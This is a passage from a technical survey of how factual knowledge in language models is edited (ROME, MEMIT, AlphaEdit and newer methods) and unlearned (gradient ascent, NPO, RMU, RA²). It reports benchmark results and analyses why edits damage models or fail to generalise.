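In rare cases a single edit does ruin a large model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to apply each of the roughly 22,000 edits in the CounterFact dataset to a fresh copy of a model. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary text rose above 1,000, which happened with 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2 7B. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61 per cent to zero.

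A locality test can fail to detect that an edit has caused a model to collapse. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 and a perfect locality score. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, left perplexity unchanged but scored zero on locality. Averages across edits also hide collapses, because fewer than one edit in 200 causes one.

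In the two GPT models, the subject of most dangerous edits was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". In Llama 2, the subject was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." Yang and colleagues found that editing had changed the weights of a collapsed copy of Llama 2 far more than those of a healthy one. They left the cause of these huge changes to later work.

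ROME's formula suggests a likely cause for the GPT cases. The averaged key comes from texts in which other words precede the subject, and a subject at the very start of a prompt may produce a very different key. The formula divides by the dot product of $C^{-1}k_*$ and the key. If the software uses the averaged key for one and the key from the bare prompt for the other, that product can be close to zero. For example, if $C$ is the identity, the averaged key is $(1, 0)$ and the bare key is $(0.01, 1)$, the formula would divide by 0.01 instead of 1, making the change to the weights a hundred times too large. Such a collapse would be a fault in the calculation and only weak evidence about the risk of changing facts about Canada.

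### Whether the model has learned the fact

A more basic objection is that even successful edits may not teach the model a fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that most reported success is illusory. Editing methods search for the smallest change to a model that produces a chosen word, much as adversarial attacks search for the smallest change to an input that fools a classifier. They suspect that edits exploit the same sort of meaningless shortcut, and that researchers missed this because they never tested cases where the new answer should not appear.

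They tested nine methods, including MEMIT but not ROME. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then checked whether the model also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B:

| Test set | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
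| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

They also edited the model with the negated sentence, that the actress's mother tongue is *not* English. When they then asked the ordinary question, the model gave the new word in 81.5 per cent of the Multi-CounterFact cases. This is unsurprising, because ROME and MEMIT both search only for a value that makes "English" more probable, and they write that value at the actress's name, before the network has processed "is not".

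In another test, researchers asked an edited Qwen2.5 model whether the new fact was true or false. The model gave the new answer to the direct question in 93.4 per cent of the Multi-CounterFact cases but judged the same fact true in only 37.3 per cent. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the model rejected the new fact more often than it accepted it. This fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that the old fact survives elsewhere in the network.

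On Wiki-Counterfact, none of the nine methods made Llama give the new answer after "is not" more than 8.2 per cent of the time, so Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they say that every method fails the negation test on every dataset. Language models may also handle unfinished sentences ending in "is not" badly before any edit, and the models had received 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so some of the failures could come from accumulated damage. The true-or-false test is more convincing because it uses a complete question.

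Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence that edits can generalize. They asked edited chat models two-step questions as a user would, such as what language is spoken in the country where a landmark stands, after editing the landmark's location. Another language model graded how well each answer agreed with the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 out of 100 before a ROME edit and 65.8 after it. The same edits had seemed to generalize poorly under the older test, in which the model has to complete an unfinished sentence. More capable models also scored higher.

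Both sets of results can be right. In 81.3 per cent of the correct answers that Ye and colleagues analysed, the edited Qwen model stated the first step before the second. Once the model has written that the tower is in Rome, the new fact is part of its input, and it can reason from that fact as it would from a user's prompt. The edit needs only to produce the right word at the first step, so an edited model that writes out its reasoning may use a new fact well even though its weights hold little more than a link between a name and a word.

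### Suppressing one memorized passage

Some edits are meant to stop a model from reciting a particular text, without adding a new fact. In Hakimi and colleagues' method, the editor finds neurons that push the model towards the next word of the passage and changes their output vectors to push away from that word. A least-squares calculation keeps changes to the neurons' direct effects on all other words as small as possible.

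Researchers tried to stop OLMo-7B from reciting 634 passages by changing at most five output vectors for each, restoring the weights between passages. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it still recited 14.5 per cent of the passages. When the researchers generated 21 continuations of each passage by several methods, at least one closely matched the original for 24.5 per cent of the passages. Allowing up to twenty changes reduced this to 2.1 per cent.

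The damage was concentrated on the suppressed words. In other contexts where the unedited model had correctly predicted one of those words, five changes disrupted 19.3 per cent of the predictions and twenty disrupted 53.3 per cent. Five changes moved scores on general benchmarks by less than 0.4 points. An older method, REVS, disrupted only 4.1 per cent of the predictions of suppressed words but left 32.0 per cent of the passages recoverable. Hakimi and colleagues found that no method was consistently best across models, and REVS suppressed more passages on the other three models they tried.

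### Why training had not already made the change

Replacing an outdated fact, such as a former prime minister's name, passes the optimality challenge as an altered tradeoff. It could also count as lag, since training on newer text would have made the same correction. Either way, we have no reason to suspect that the old name serves a hidden purpose. The same goes for a fact the model failed to learn.

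Most of the experiments, however, insert falsehoods, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Training did not teach the model this because it would have made the model worse at predicting text, and everything else the model has learned about the tower, Paris and Rome still contradicts it. The only reason to make such an edit is value discordance, meaning that the experimenter wants a false statement even though it makes the model worse at the task it was trained for. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from the falsehood itself, and true updates to little-known facts could be safer.

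ROME's method is harder to defend. Further training on news about an election would include many sentences about the new prime minister's party, predecessor and cabinet, and gradient descent could change any weight to fit them. ROME changes one matrix to fit one sentence. Its advantage is that it takes little compute, but there is no reason to think it stores the fact better, since gradient descent could have made the same change.

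The artificial rings provide a fairly direct test, because Nishi and colleagues also used ROME to correct facts that their network had got wrong. Recall fell by about 22 percentage points on average, on the edited ring and the other two alike, even though these edits should have improved the network by its own training objective. Edits that distorted the rings more also reduced accuracy more. Since the new facts agreed with everything else in that world, the damage must have come from how ROME wrote them.

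## Thousands of fact edits in sequence

Keeping a model up to date by editing would mean making thousands of changes to the same copy, so the small disturbance that each edit leaves behind could add up. With random keys in a space of 4,096 dimensions, one edit moves the output for an unrelated key by only about 1/64 of a full shift. If the edits also push in random directions, their disturbances partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 4,096 edits it reaches

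$$\sqrt{4096} \times \tfrac{1}{64} = 1$$

so an output that nobody meant to change has moved as far as an edited one. If the disturbances all point the same way, that takes only 64 edits.

### Writing many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to large batches of facts with a method they called MEMIT. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts, $V_1$ their target values and $K_0$ the keys of everything the layer already stores. The new keys still need a shift of $R = V_1 - WK_1$. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ to the weights that minimizes

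$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - R \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term is the part of the new facts that the edit fails to write, and the second is the disturbance to old knowledge. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = K_0 K_0^{\top}$$

Nobody has a list of all the old keys, so MEMIT estimates $C_0$ from a sample of text and multiplies the estimate by a number that sets how much weight old knowledge gets relative to new.

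ROME makes the edited key return exactly its new value, while MEMIT moves the key's output only part of the way there. In the example with the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, if $C_0$ is 0.25 times the identity matrix, the tower gets $1/(1 + 0.25)$, or 80 per cent, of its intended shift. The Louvre's unwanted shift falls from 60 to 48 per cent.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J it edits six layers, starting with the lowest. The first layer supplies a sixth of the shift, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the activations after each layer because changing one layer alters the keys of the next.

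After 10,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch, GPT-J rated the new answer above the old one 98.9 per cent of the time (its efficacy score), and its locality score had fallen from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. When ROME was used to make the edits one at a time, performance began to degrade at 32 edits, and by 10,000, efficacy, generalization and locality were all about 50 per cent. These scores only measure which of two answers the model prefers, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would get about 50 per cent on each. Ordinary training on the same 10,000 facts reached an efficacy of 99.4 per cent, but locality fell to 46.9 per cent and the model could no longer write properly.

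### Damage from one edit after another

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, followed the decline under ROME more closely. They made up to 1,000 CounterFact edits, one after another, to the same copy of GPT-J or GPT-2 XL. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but locality fell steadily, the model began to forget earlier edits, and it slowly got worse at tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit disabled the model. It forgot nearly all earlier edits and could no longer do any of the tasks, and new edits began to fail.

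On average, these disabling edits left the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did. They resemble the rare edits that ruin a fresh copy of a model, so the sudden collapse may come partly from eventually hitting a faulty edit. The gradual decline before the collapse needs another explanation, such as the accumulating overlaps. Gupta and colleagues also found both phases with MEMIT. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) showed that edits meant to improve a model's factual accuracy often weakened its reasoning and question answering.

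Making edits in sequence seems to do more damage than making them all at once. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J in 20 batches of 100, and locality fell from 83.1 to 63.6 per cent, a larger loss than the single batch of 10,000 caused. A single batch lets the formula balance all the new facts against one another, whereas each later batch in a sequence starts from a model that the earlier ones have changed. An editor who keeps a list of every edit could therefore reapply the whole list to the original weights in one batch from time to time, which takes MEMIT about seven and a half hours for 10,000 facts on GPT-J.

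### Keeping edits away from old keys

MEMIT weighs old knowledge against new. AlphaEdit instead tries to rule out any disturbance to old knowledge by restricting an edit to directions that the old keys don't use. Mathematicians call these directions the null space of $K_0$. If $P$ is the matrix that removes everything outside the null space, then $PK_0 = 0$, and for any change $\Delta$

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta P K_0 = WK_0$$

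so the layer's output for every old key stays the same. To build $P$, Fang and colleagues collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia and find the perpendicular directions of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the keys use it. They keep the directions that the keys don't use. AlphaEdit then minimizes

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

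where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term protects those edits, and the third keeps the change small. The solution is

$$\Delta P = R K_1^{\top} P\,(K_p K_p^{\top} P + K_1 K_1^{\top} P + I)^{-1}$$

This protection has a cost. In the two-key example, sparing the Louvre made the change to the weights 1.25 times as large. For any two keys of length 1 with overlap $c$, the factor is

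$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

which rises to about 7.1 for an overlap of 0.99.

Because AlphaEdit penalizes large changes, protecting other facts also weakens the edit. In the example, its formula gives the tower 50 per cent of the shift with no projection and 39 per cent with the Louvre protected. If the protected key overlapped the tower's by 0.96, the tower would get only 7 per cent.

### How far the protection lasts

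Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 edits and saw no decline on general language tasks with up to 3,000. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026), Suresh and Hariharan confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and extended the tests to 10,000. Each cell below gives efficacy and then locality on CounterFact, in per cent.

| Model | Before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
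|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |

At 5,000 edits, every score is close to 50 per cent, the score of a ruined model. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, but this doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. They leave open whether that recovery was real. The editable layers of the four models also range in width from 6,400 to 16,384 neurons, so it would be odd for them all to fill up at the same point. GPT-J also did not collapse on the general language tasks. A fault in the test at 5,000 edits therefore seems at least as likely as a limit shared by all four models.

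The losses on general tasks are better evidence of a limit. Llama 3 8B held up through about 5,000 edits and then declined. By 10,000, its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1 on MMLU, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Its score also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The drop shows that the model had become worse at telling them apart, but it could come from answering more harmful requests or from refusing more harmless ones.

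AlphaEdit worked better on some newer models than on others. On Qwen2.5-3B, 2,000 edits reached an efficacy of 99.8 per cent and lowered locality only from 84.0 to 80.0. On Gemma 2 2B, efficacy reached 45.3 per cent and locality fell from 86.1 to 55.2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalization step after Gemma's feed-forward layer, which rescales the edit before it reaches the residual stream. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that model had rated true and false answers almost at random before any edit, so its result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

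The edited models in this study also wrote incoherent text, even when their efficacy and locality scores matched those in the original paper. A bug in the published text-generation code caused part of the problem. The researchers could not determine whether the rest came from the code or from the edits.

### Why locality falls despite the guarantee

The locality of Llama 3 8B fell by 20 points after 2,000 edits, even though AlphaEdit is meant to keep the layer's output for old keys unchanged. One reason is that the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and a question about a neighbouring subject may produce a key outside the sample. Another is that eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero in practice. AlphaEdit treats every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as empty, although keys from ordinary text still have small components in those directions.

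The second reason matters a great deal. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the projection in Llama 3 8B removes only a few dozen directions, so $P$ is almost the identity matrix and leaves most edits nearly unchanged. When they switched off the projection and kept the rest of AlphaEdit, efficacy, generalization and locality stayed about the same in most of the settings they tried.

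Most of the protection instead came from the penalty on large changes. When Yang and colleagues made this penalty extremely weak, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and performance collapsed. With a penalty of at least 0.001 (AlphaEdit's default is 1), the updates stayed bounded. Compounding growth can make a collapse look sudden. If each batch's update were 10 per cent larger than the last, the twentieth would be about six times the size of the first, and the hundredth more than 12,000 times.

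Yang and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold to make the projection remove more directions. Locality improved, but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply because the removed directions also carried information needed for the edits. The two-key example has the same problem when the keys are closely aligned. Strengthening AlphaEdit's guarantee therefore leaves less room to make edits, and the default settings favour leaving that room over a stronger guarantee.

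### Fragile directions

Ren and colleagues offer a more general theory of why small edits might do large damage. They take the outputs of a layer for $n$ inputs, subtract the average, and use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which the outputs vary. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, the typical size of the signal in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. When an edit moves the output by $c_k$ along it, the relative change is

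$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the signal typically has size 10 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and an edit adds 0.01 to both. $R_k$ is 0.001 in the first direction, where the edit hardly matters, and 10 in the second, where the edit is ten times as large as the original signal. In the fifteenth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about four million times the smallest, so a change of the same size can be negligible in one direction and much larger than the signal in another.

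The argument rests on three assumptions: the signal is very weak in some directions (which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse), each edit is small enough for a first-order approximation, and the directions stay roughly the same during a short series of edits. Under these assumptions, if $T$ edits all push the same way, the relative change in a weak direction is $T$ times that of one edit. Their measurements show that the weak directions drift quickly as edits accumulate, so the third assumption soon fails. They argue that this makes the problem worse, because the edits then also rearrange the directions.

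"Collapse" is a strong word for what Ren and colleagues measured. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry a substantial part of the signal, was 78 per cent of the maximum in the fifteenth layer, though only 25 per cent in the last. More importantly, a large relative change in a direction matters only if later layers respond to it. If a signal of 0.001 has little effect on them, a tenfold increase to 0.01 may have little effect too. Ren and colleagues accept that a high $R_k$ indicates a risk but doesn't prove that the model will fail.

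To connect the theory to behaviour, they compared $R_k$ with test scores over a series of edits. With ROME, higher $R_k$ went with worse scores on all four measures, with rank correlations between −0.86 and −0.91. MEMIT showed a similar pattern on three of the four. With AlphaEdit, none of the correlations was statistically significant. Even the strong correlations are limited evidence of a causal link, because $R_k$ and the damage would both grow with the number of edits even without one.

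### Retrieval as the alternative

The benchmark that Ren and colleagues ran is more persuasive than their theory. Many tests of editing supply part of the answer or only compare two options, whereas here the models had to write their answers freely, and a larger language model judged whether the meaning was right. The comparison included SCR, a simple retrieval method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. It also included GRACE, which leaves the weights alone but stores replacement activations. These are the scores for a version of Llama 8B trained to reason at length, after a series of edits from zsRE:

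| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| GRACE | 38.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

Retrieval beat every weight-editing method in this benchmark, including on two other models and on a dataset of events that each involve several linked facts. The unedited model got only 15.5 per cent of the unrelated questions right, so these locality figures are not comparable with those from CounterFact. Editing with AlphaEdit cut that score by about half.

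Adding entries to a store causes no cumulative damage to the network, because the weights never change. But the search has to find the right entry. If a store contains the new location of the Eiffel Tower, a question that names the tower will probably retrieve it. A question about what to see in Paris might not, and the model could still recommend the tower. SCR also got more than half of the implied questions wrong.

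Ren and colleagues also tested mathematical reasoning. After 100 edits, accuracy dropped almost to zero with ROME but stayed close to the original with AlphaEdit, and sometimes improved slightly. Their conclusion that weight editing consistently damages core abilities is therefore too broad, at least at 100 edits.

Another problem appeared in models that reason before answering. An edited model would often start with the new fact, return to the old one during its reasoning, and invent an explanation to reconcile them. Earlier evidence that edited chat models handle two-step questions well came from cases in which the model wrote down the new fact and kept to it. The old fact may survive in other layers, and it has more chances to reappear in a longer chain of reasoning.

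### Newer editors that report little damage

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 seem to avoid most of the damage. FisherEdit builds on the finding that AlphaEdit's size penalty does most of the work. It replaces the uniform penalty with

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the average squared slope of the loss with respect to each weight, measured on 1,000 questions from MMLU. This approximates the curvature term of the Taylor argument, with each weight treated separately. Suppose two weights have $F$ values of 100 and 1, and an edit needs their changes to add up to 1. Splitting the change equally costs about 25. FisherEdit would put 99 per cent of it on the less sensitive weight, at a cost of about 1.

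After about 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 75.7 per cent on locality and AlphaEdit scored 73.3. Much of that gap was due to chance, since the averages were 73.9 and 73.8 when Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random orderings of the edits. FisherEdit had a clearer lead on paraphrases, at 2.5 points. The base version of Llama 3 scores 89 per cent on locality, and if the unedited Instruct model scores close to that, both methods still cause a substantial loss among neighbouring facts.

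The same study shows how much the choice of general tests matters. AlphaEdit had looked harmless on six language tasks after 3,000 edits, but Yang and colleagues found noticeable drops in programming and graduate-level science after only 1,000. With FisherEdit, performance on both stayed stable, and the edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly, from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000.

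*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits long passages of text instead of single facts. It uses a soft penalty to protect pretrained knowledge, much as MEMIT does, and projects each new edit away from the keys of all earlier ones. After 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on three language tasks had changed by about one percentage point or less, while three rival methods, not including AlphaEdit, had collapsed. However, each independent key that the projection protects removes one direction from later edits. If every passage contributed ten such keys, a layer with 14,000 neurons would have no directions left after 1,400 passages.

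Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, leave the model's weights unchanged. Their software checks whether a prompt contains the name of an edited subject, allowing for small spelling differences. If it does, a small separate network generates a new activation for that name, and the software swaps it in at one layer. They report that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B kept their general abilities with 10,000 such edits active at once.

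| Method | Edits | General tests | How the edits arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3,000 | Six language tasks | In batches of 100 |
| FisherEdit | About 1,000 | Programming, science, common sense, following instructions, perplexity | In batches of 100 |
| ManiEdit | 500 long passages | Language tasks and MMLU | One at a time |
| Latent Knowledge Scalpel | 10,000 | School arithmetic, inference, sentiment | All at once |

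The Latent Knowledge Scalpel was tested with the most edits, but its general tests were the least demanding. An arithmetic problem seldom names an edited subject, so the original network usually answers it unmodified. Side effects are more likely in questions that contain a matching name, such as other questions about the same person or questions about someone with a similar name. The edit counts in the table are therefore a poor guide to which method is safest. None of the three newer methods was tested on general tasks over a series as long as the one in which AlphaEdit eventually damaged Llama 3 8B.

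### The optimality challenge for a long series

The optimality challenge has the same answer for each fact in a long series of edits as it does for a single edit. The answer is altered tradeoffs if the update is true and value discordance if it is false. But a series can still be unsafe even when there is a good answer for every edit in it.

MEMIT's derivation shows why. It assumes that training already found the best weights for the old keys, so the damage grows with the square of the total change, as in the Taylor argument. If a hundred equal edits all disturb the old outputs in the same way, together they do 10,000 times as much damage as one, and the hundredth adds 199 times as much as the first. If their disturbances are unrelated, the total damage is only about a hundred times that of one edit. Real edits presumably fall in between. So seeing no harm after the first hundred edits is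 little reason to expect none from the next thousand, even if every new fact is true.

The challenge also implies that true facts should do less damage than false ones, and the results fit this but are weak evidence for it. Inserting 10,000 true facts from zsRE with MEMIT lowered GPT-J's locality from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent, while inserting CounterFact's false facts lowered it by almost ten points. But zsRE's locality questions are about random subjects, not neighbouring ones, so they would probably miss much of the damage. They may also partly measure whether the model answers in the expected form. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, Qwen2.5-3B's locality on zsRE rose from 37.2 to 46.3 per cent after 2,000 edits that should have taught it nothing about those questions. A fair test would insert true and false facts about the same subjects and use the same neighbouring questions for both.

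The case for retrieval is stronger because training could not have attached a database to the network, so the absence of one is no sign that adding it would do harm. Retrieved text can still mislead the model on a particular question, but deleting the entry removes the effect.

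## Removing knowledge by unlearning

Unlearning aims to delete knowledge from a network, which retrieval can't do, although it can supply new facts. One reason to unlearn is that the training data contained private or copyrighted text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites EU and California privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, and the risk that a model will reproduce passages from books.

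The other motive is to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round this with specially written prompts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer, because a model can't reveal what it doesn't know. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are close to hazardous knowledge but not dangerous themselves. In biology, they want to keep basic facts, such as what mitochondria do, and remove expert virology, which should leave the model unable to help someone make a weapon.

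### Gradient ascent

The simplest method runs training backwards, using gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set. Editors usually add a retain term and minimize

$$-L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta)$$

where $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the forget loss and the retain loss, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the retain set.

Gradient ascent does so much damage because it pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving. If the model gives the unwanted answer a probability of $p$, the push on that answer's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is about ten times stronger when $p$ is 0.01 than when $p$ is 0.9. The loss also has no upper limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain term, the model soon lost its general abilities and wrote gibberish.

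The retain term limits the damage, but it directly protects only the examples in the retain set and provides no criterion for when to stop. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that the forget loss sometimes kept rising past the level of a model retrained without the data. Updates on one batch of the forget set also raised the loss on examples outside that batch, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

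### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to make the push fade. They adapted it from a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, keeping only the answer to avoid. NPO minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

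where $r$ is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The constant $\beta$ is positive. This multiplies the push of gradient ascent by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

which is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays close to 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

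In theory, NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. But it still drifts, and each update changes weights that other knowledge depends on, so editors usually add a retain term too.

### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues took a different approach, now known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the network's activations on hazardous text. (One version of their paper calls the method CUT.) *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the loss as

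$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the edited network's activation at a chosen layer and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original network's activation on the same text. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, $u$ is a random vector of length 1 that the editor fixes in advance, and $c$ sets how far to push.

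RMU has a stopping point, because the forget term reaches zero when the activation equals $c\,u$. The retain term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. However, $c\,u$ carries no information the later layers can use, so the model gives a nonsensical answer to any harmless prompt whose activations are also moved to $c\,u$.

A single word can trigger side effects after unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* used several methods to make a small Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. When the researchers asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the model trained with one of these methods, RMU, just repeated "Answer". RMU's scrambling started whenever, and only when, the word was capitalized.

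### Forgetting invented authors

Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried on the TOFU benchmark produced effective unlearning. The benchmark should be an easy case, because its 200 authors are invented and nothing else the model has learned depends on them.

Their main score, forget quality, is the p-value from a statistical test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. A value near zero means the two models clearly differ. Zhang and colleagues reported that earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of the data, while NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results even for half.

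Liu and colleagues tried to prevent excessive forgetting in two ways. They apply weaker unlearning to forget examples that resemble the retain set, since a retrained model would probably answer those well. They also use another language model to predict how a model not trained on the forget data would answer. In one example, an author's true genre was French literature, the predicted answer was science fiction, and a model without that knowledge answered alternate history. The loss on the predicted answer is a rough limit on how far to raise the loss on the true answer.

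They added both changes to NPO with a retain term and used it to make Llama 2 7B forget 5 per cent of the authors. Forget quality rose from 0.00008 to 0.96. Utility, a combined score on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, rose from 0.59 to 0.62, about the same as the retrained model's. The edited model's answers about the remaining authors still matched the correct wording less closely, with an overlap score of 0.79 against 0.98.

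These gains depended on which unlearning method was modified. When Liu and colleagues added the same changes to plain gradient ascent and made the model forget 10 per cent of the authors, utility was zero with or without them. The comparison with NPO may also overstate their method's advantage, because their own run of NPO with a retain term did far worse at 10 per cent than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it should. The paper's text and pseudocode also differ on when the limit applies, so it is hard to know which rule produced the results.

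### Knowledge that also has harmless uses

A model learns about the fictitious authors in TOFU only in a final round of training. It learns hazardous biology during pretraining, together with ordinary biology that shares its vocabulary, concepts and methods. Unlearning the hazardous material can therefore damage knowledge of ordinary biology, and *PreUnlearn* (2026) notes that general benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this damage.

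Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, looked for this damage by putting a hazardous question from WMDP before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the answer to the ordinary one. These are the percentages of correct answers for Zephyr-7B, where guessing would score about 25:

| Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
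| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 27.6 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

RMU barely lowers a model's score on ordinary MMLU, but when the questions follow a hazardous one, the same model does little better than guessing. Harmless text can have the same effect, so the problem matters even to a developer who doesn't mind the model failing for someone who has just asked about pathogens. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll. When the researchers put a harmless preface about a safety review before the question, with words such as "biosecurity", the model wrote "This is a saaaa".

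Ling and colleagues tried to fix this with RA². Like RMU, it moves activations on hazardous text, but towards nearby activations from ordinary text instead of a random vector. When the researchers reversed this direction, the model's scores on hazardous biology and ordinary MMLU stayed about the same, but its MMLU score after a hazardous question fell from 43.0 to 24.0 per cent. Much of the damage therefore depends on where the activations end up, not only on how much the model forgets. RA² still caused a large loss. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 73.0 to 50.6 per cent.

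Unlearning can also damage facts close to the target. In the Challenger experiment, the original Llama model correctly answered 44 per cent of questions about the shuttle that had nothing to do with the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. After unlearning with a fairly narrow retain set, the NPO model answered 16 per cent correctly and the RMU model none, although both did almost as well as before on general knowledge. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that performance fell more on retained examples whose representations were closer to the forget set.

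A better retain set helps. When the researchers added nearby facts and harmless uses of the word "Challenger", gradient ascent with a retain term left the model scoring 45.2 per cent on all retained questions, up from 23.8. The original model scored 51.1 per cent. NPO's score on retained questions barely changed, but it removed far more of the target knowledge. RMU still failed to remove that knowledge when the researchers varied the questions.

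### Separating harmful from harmless uses

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) tested whether unlearning can remove the harmful use of a concept and keep its harmless use. They built 2,583 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, covering 68 concepts such as encryption and social engineering. They trained models on both kinds of text and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful ones. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, scoring helpfulness on harmless questions and harmfulness on harmful ones.

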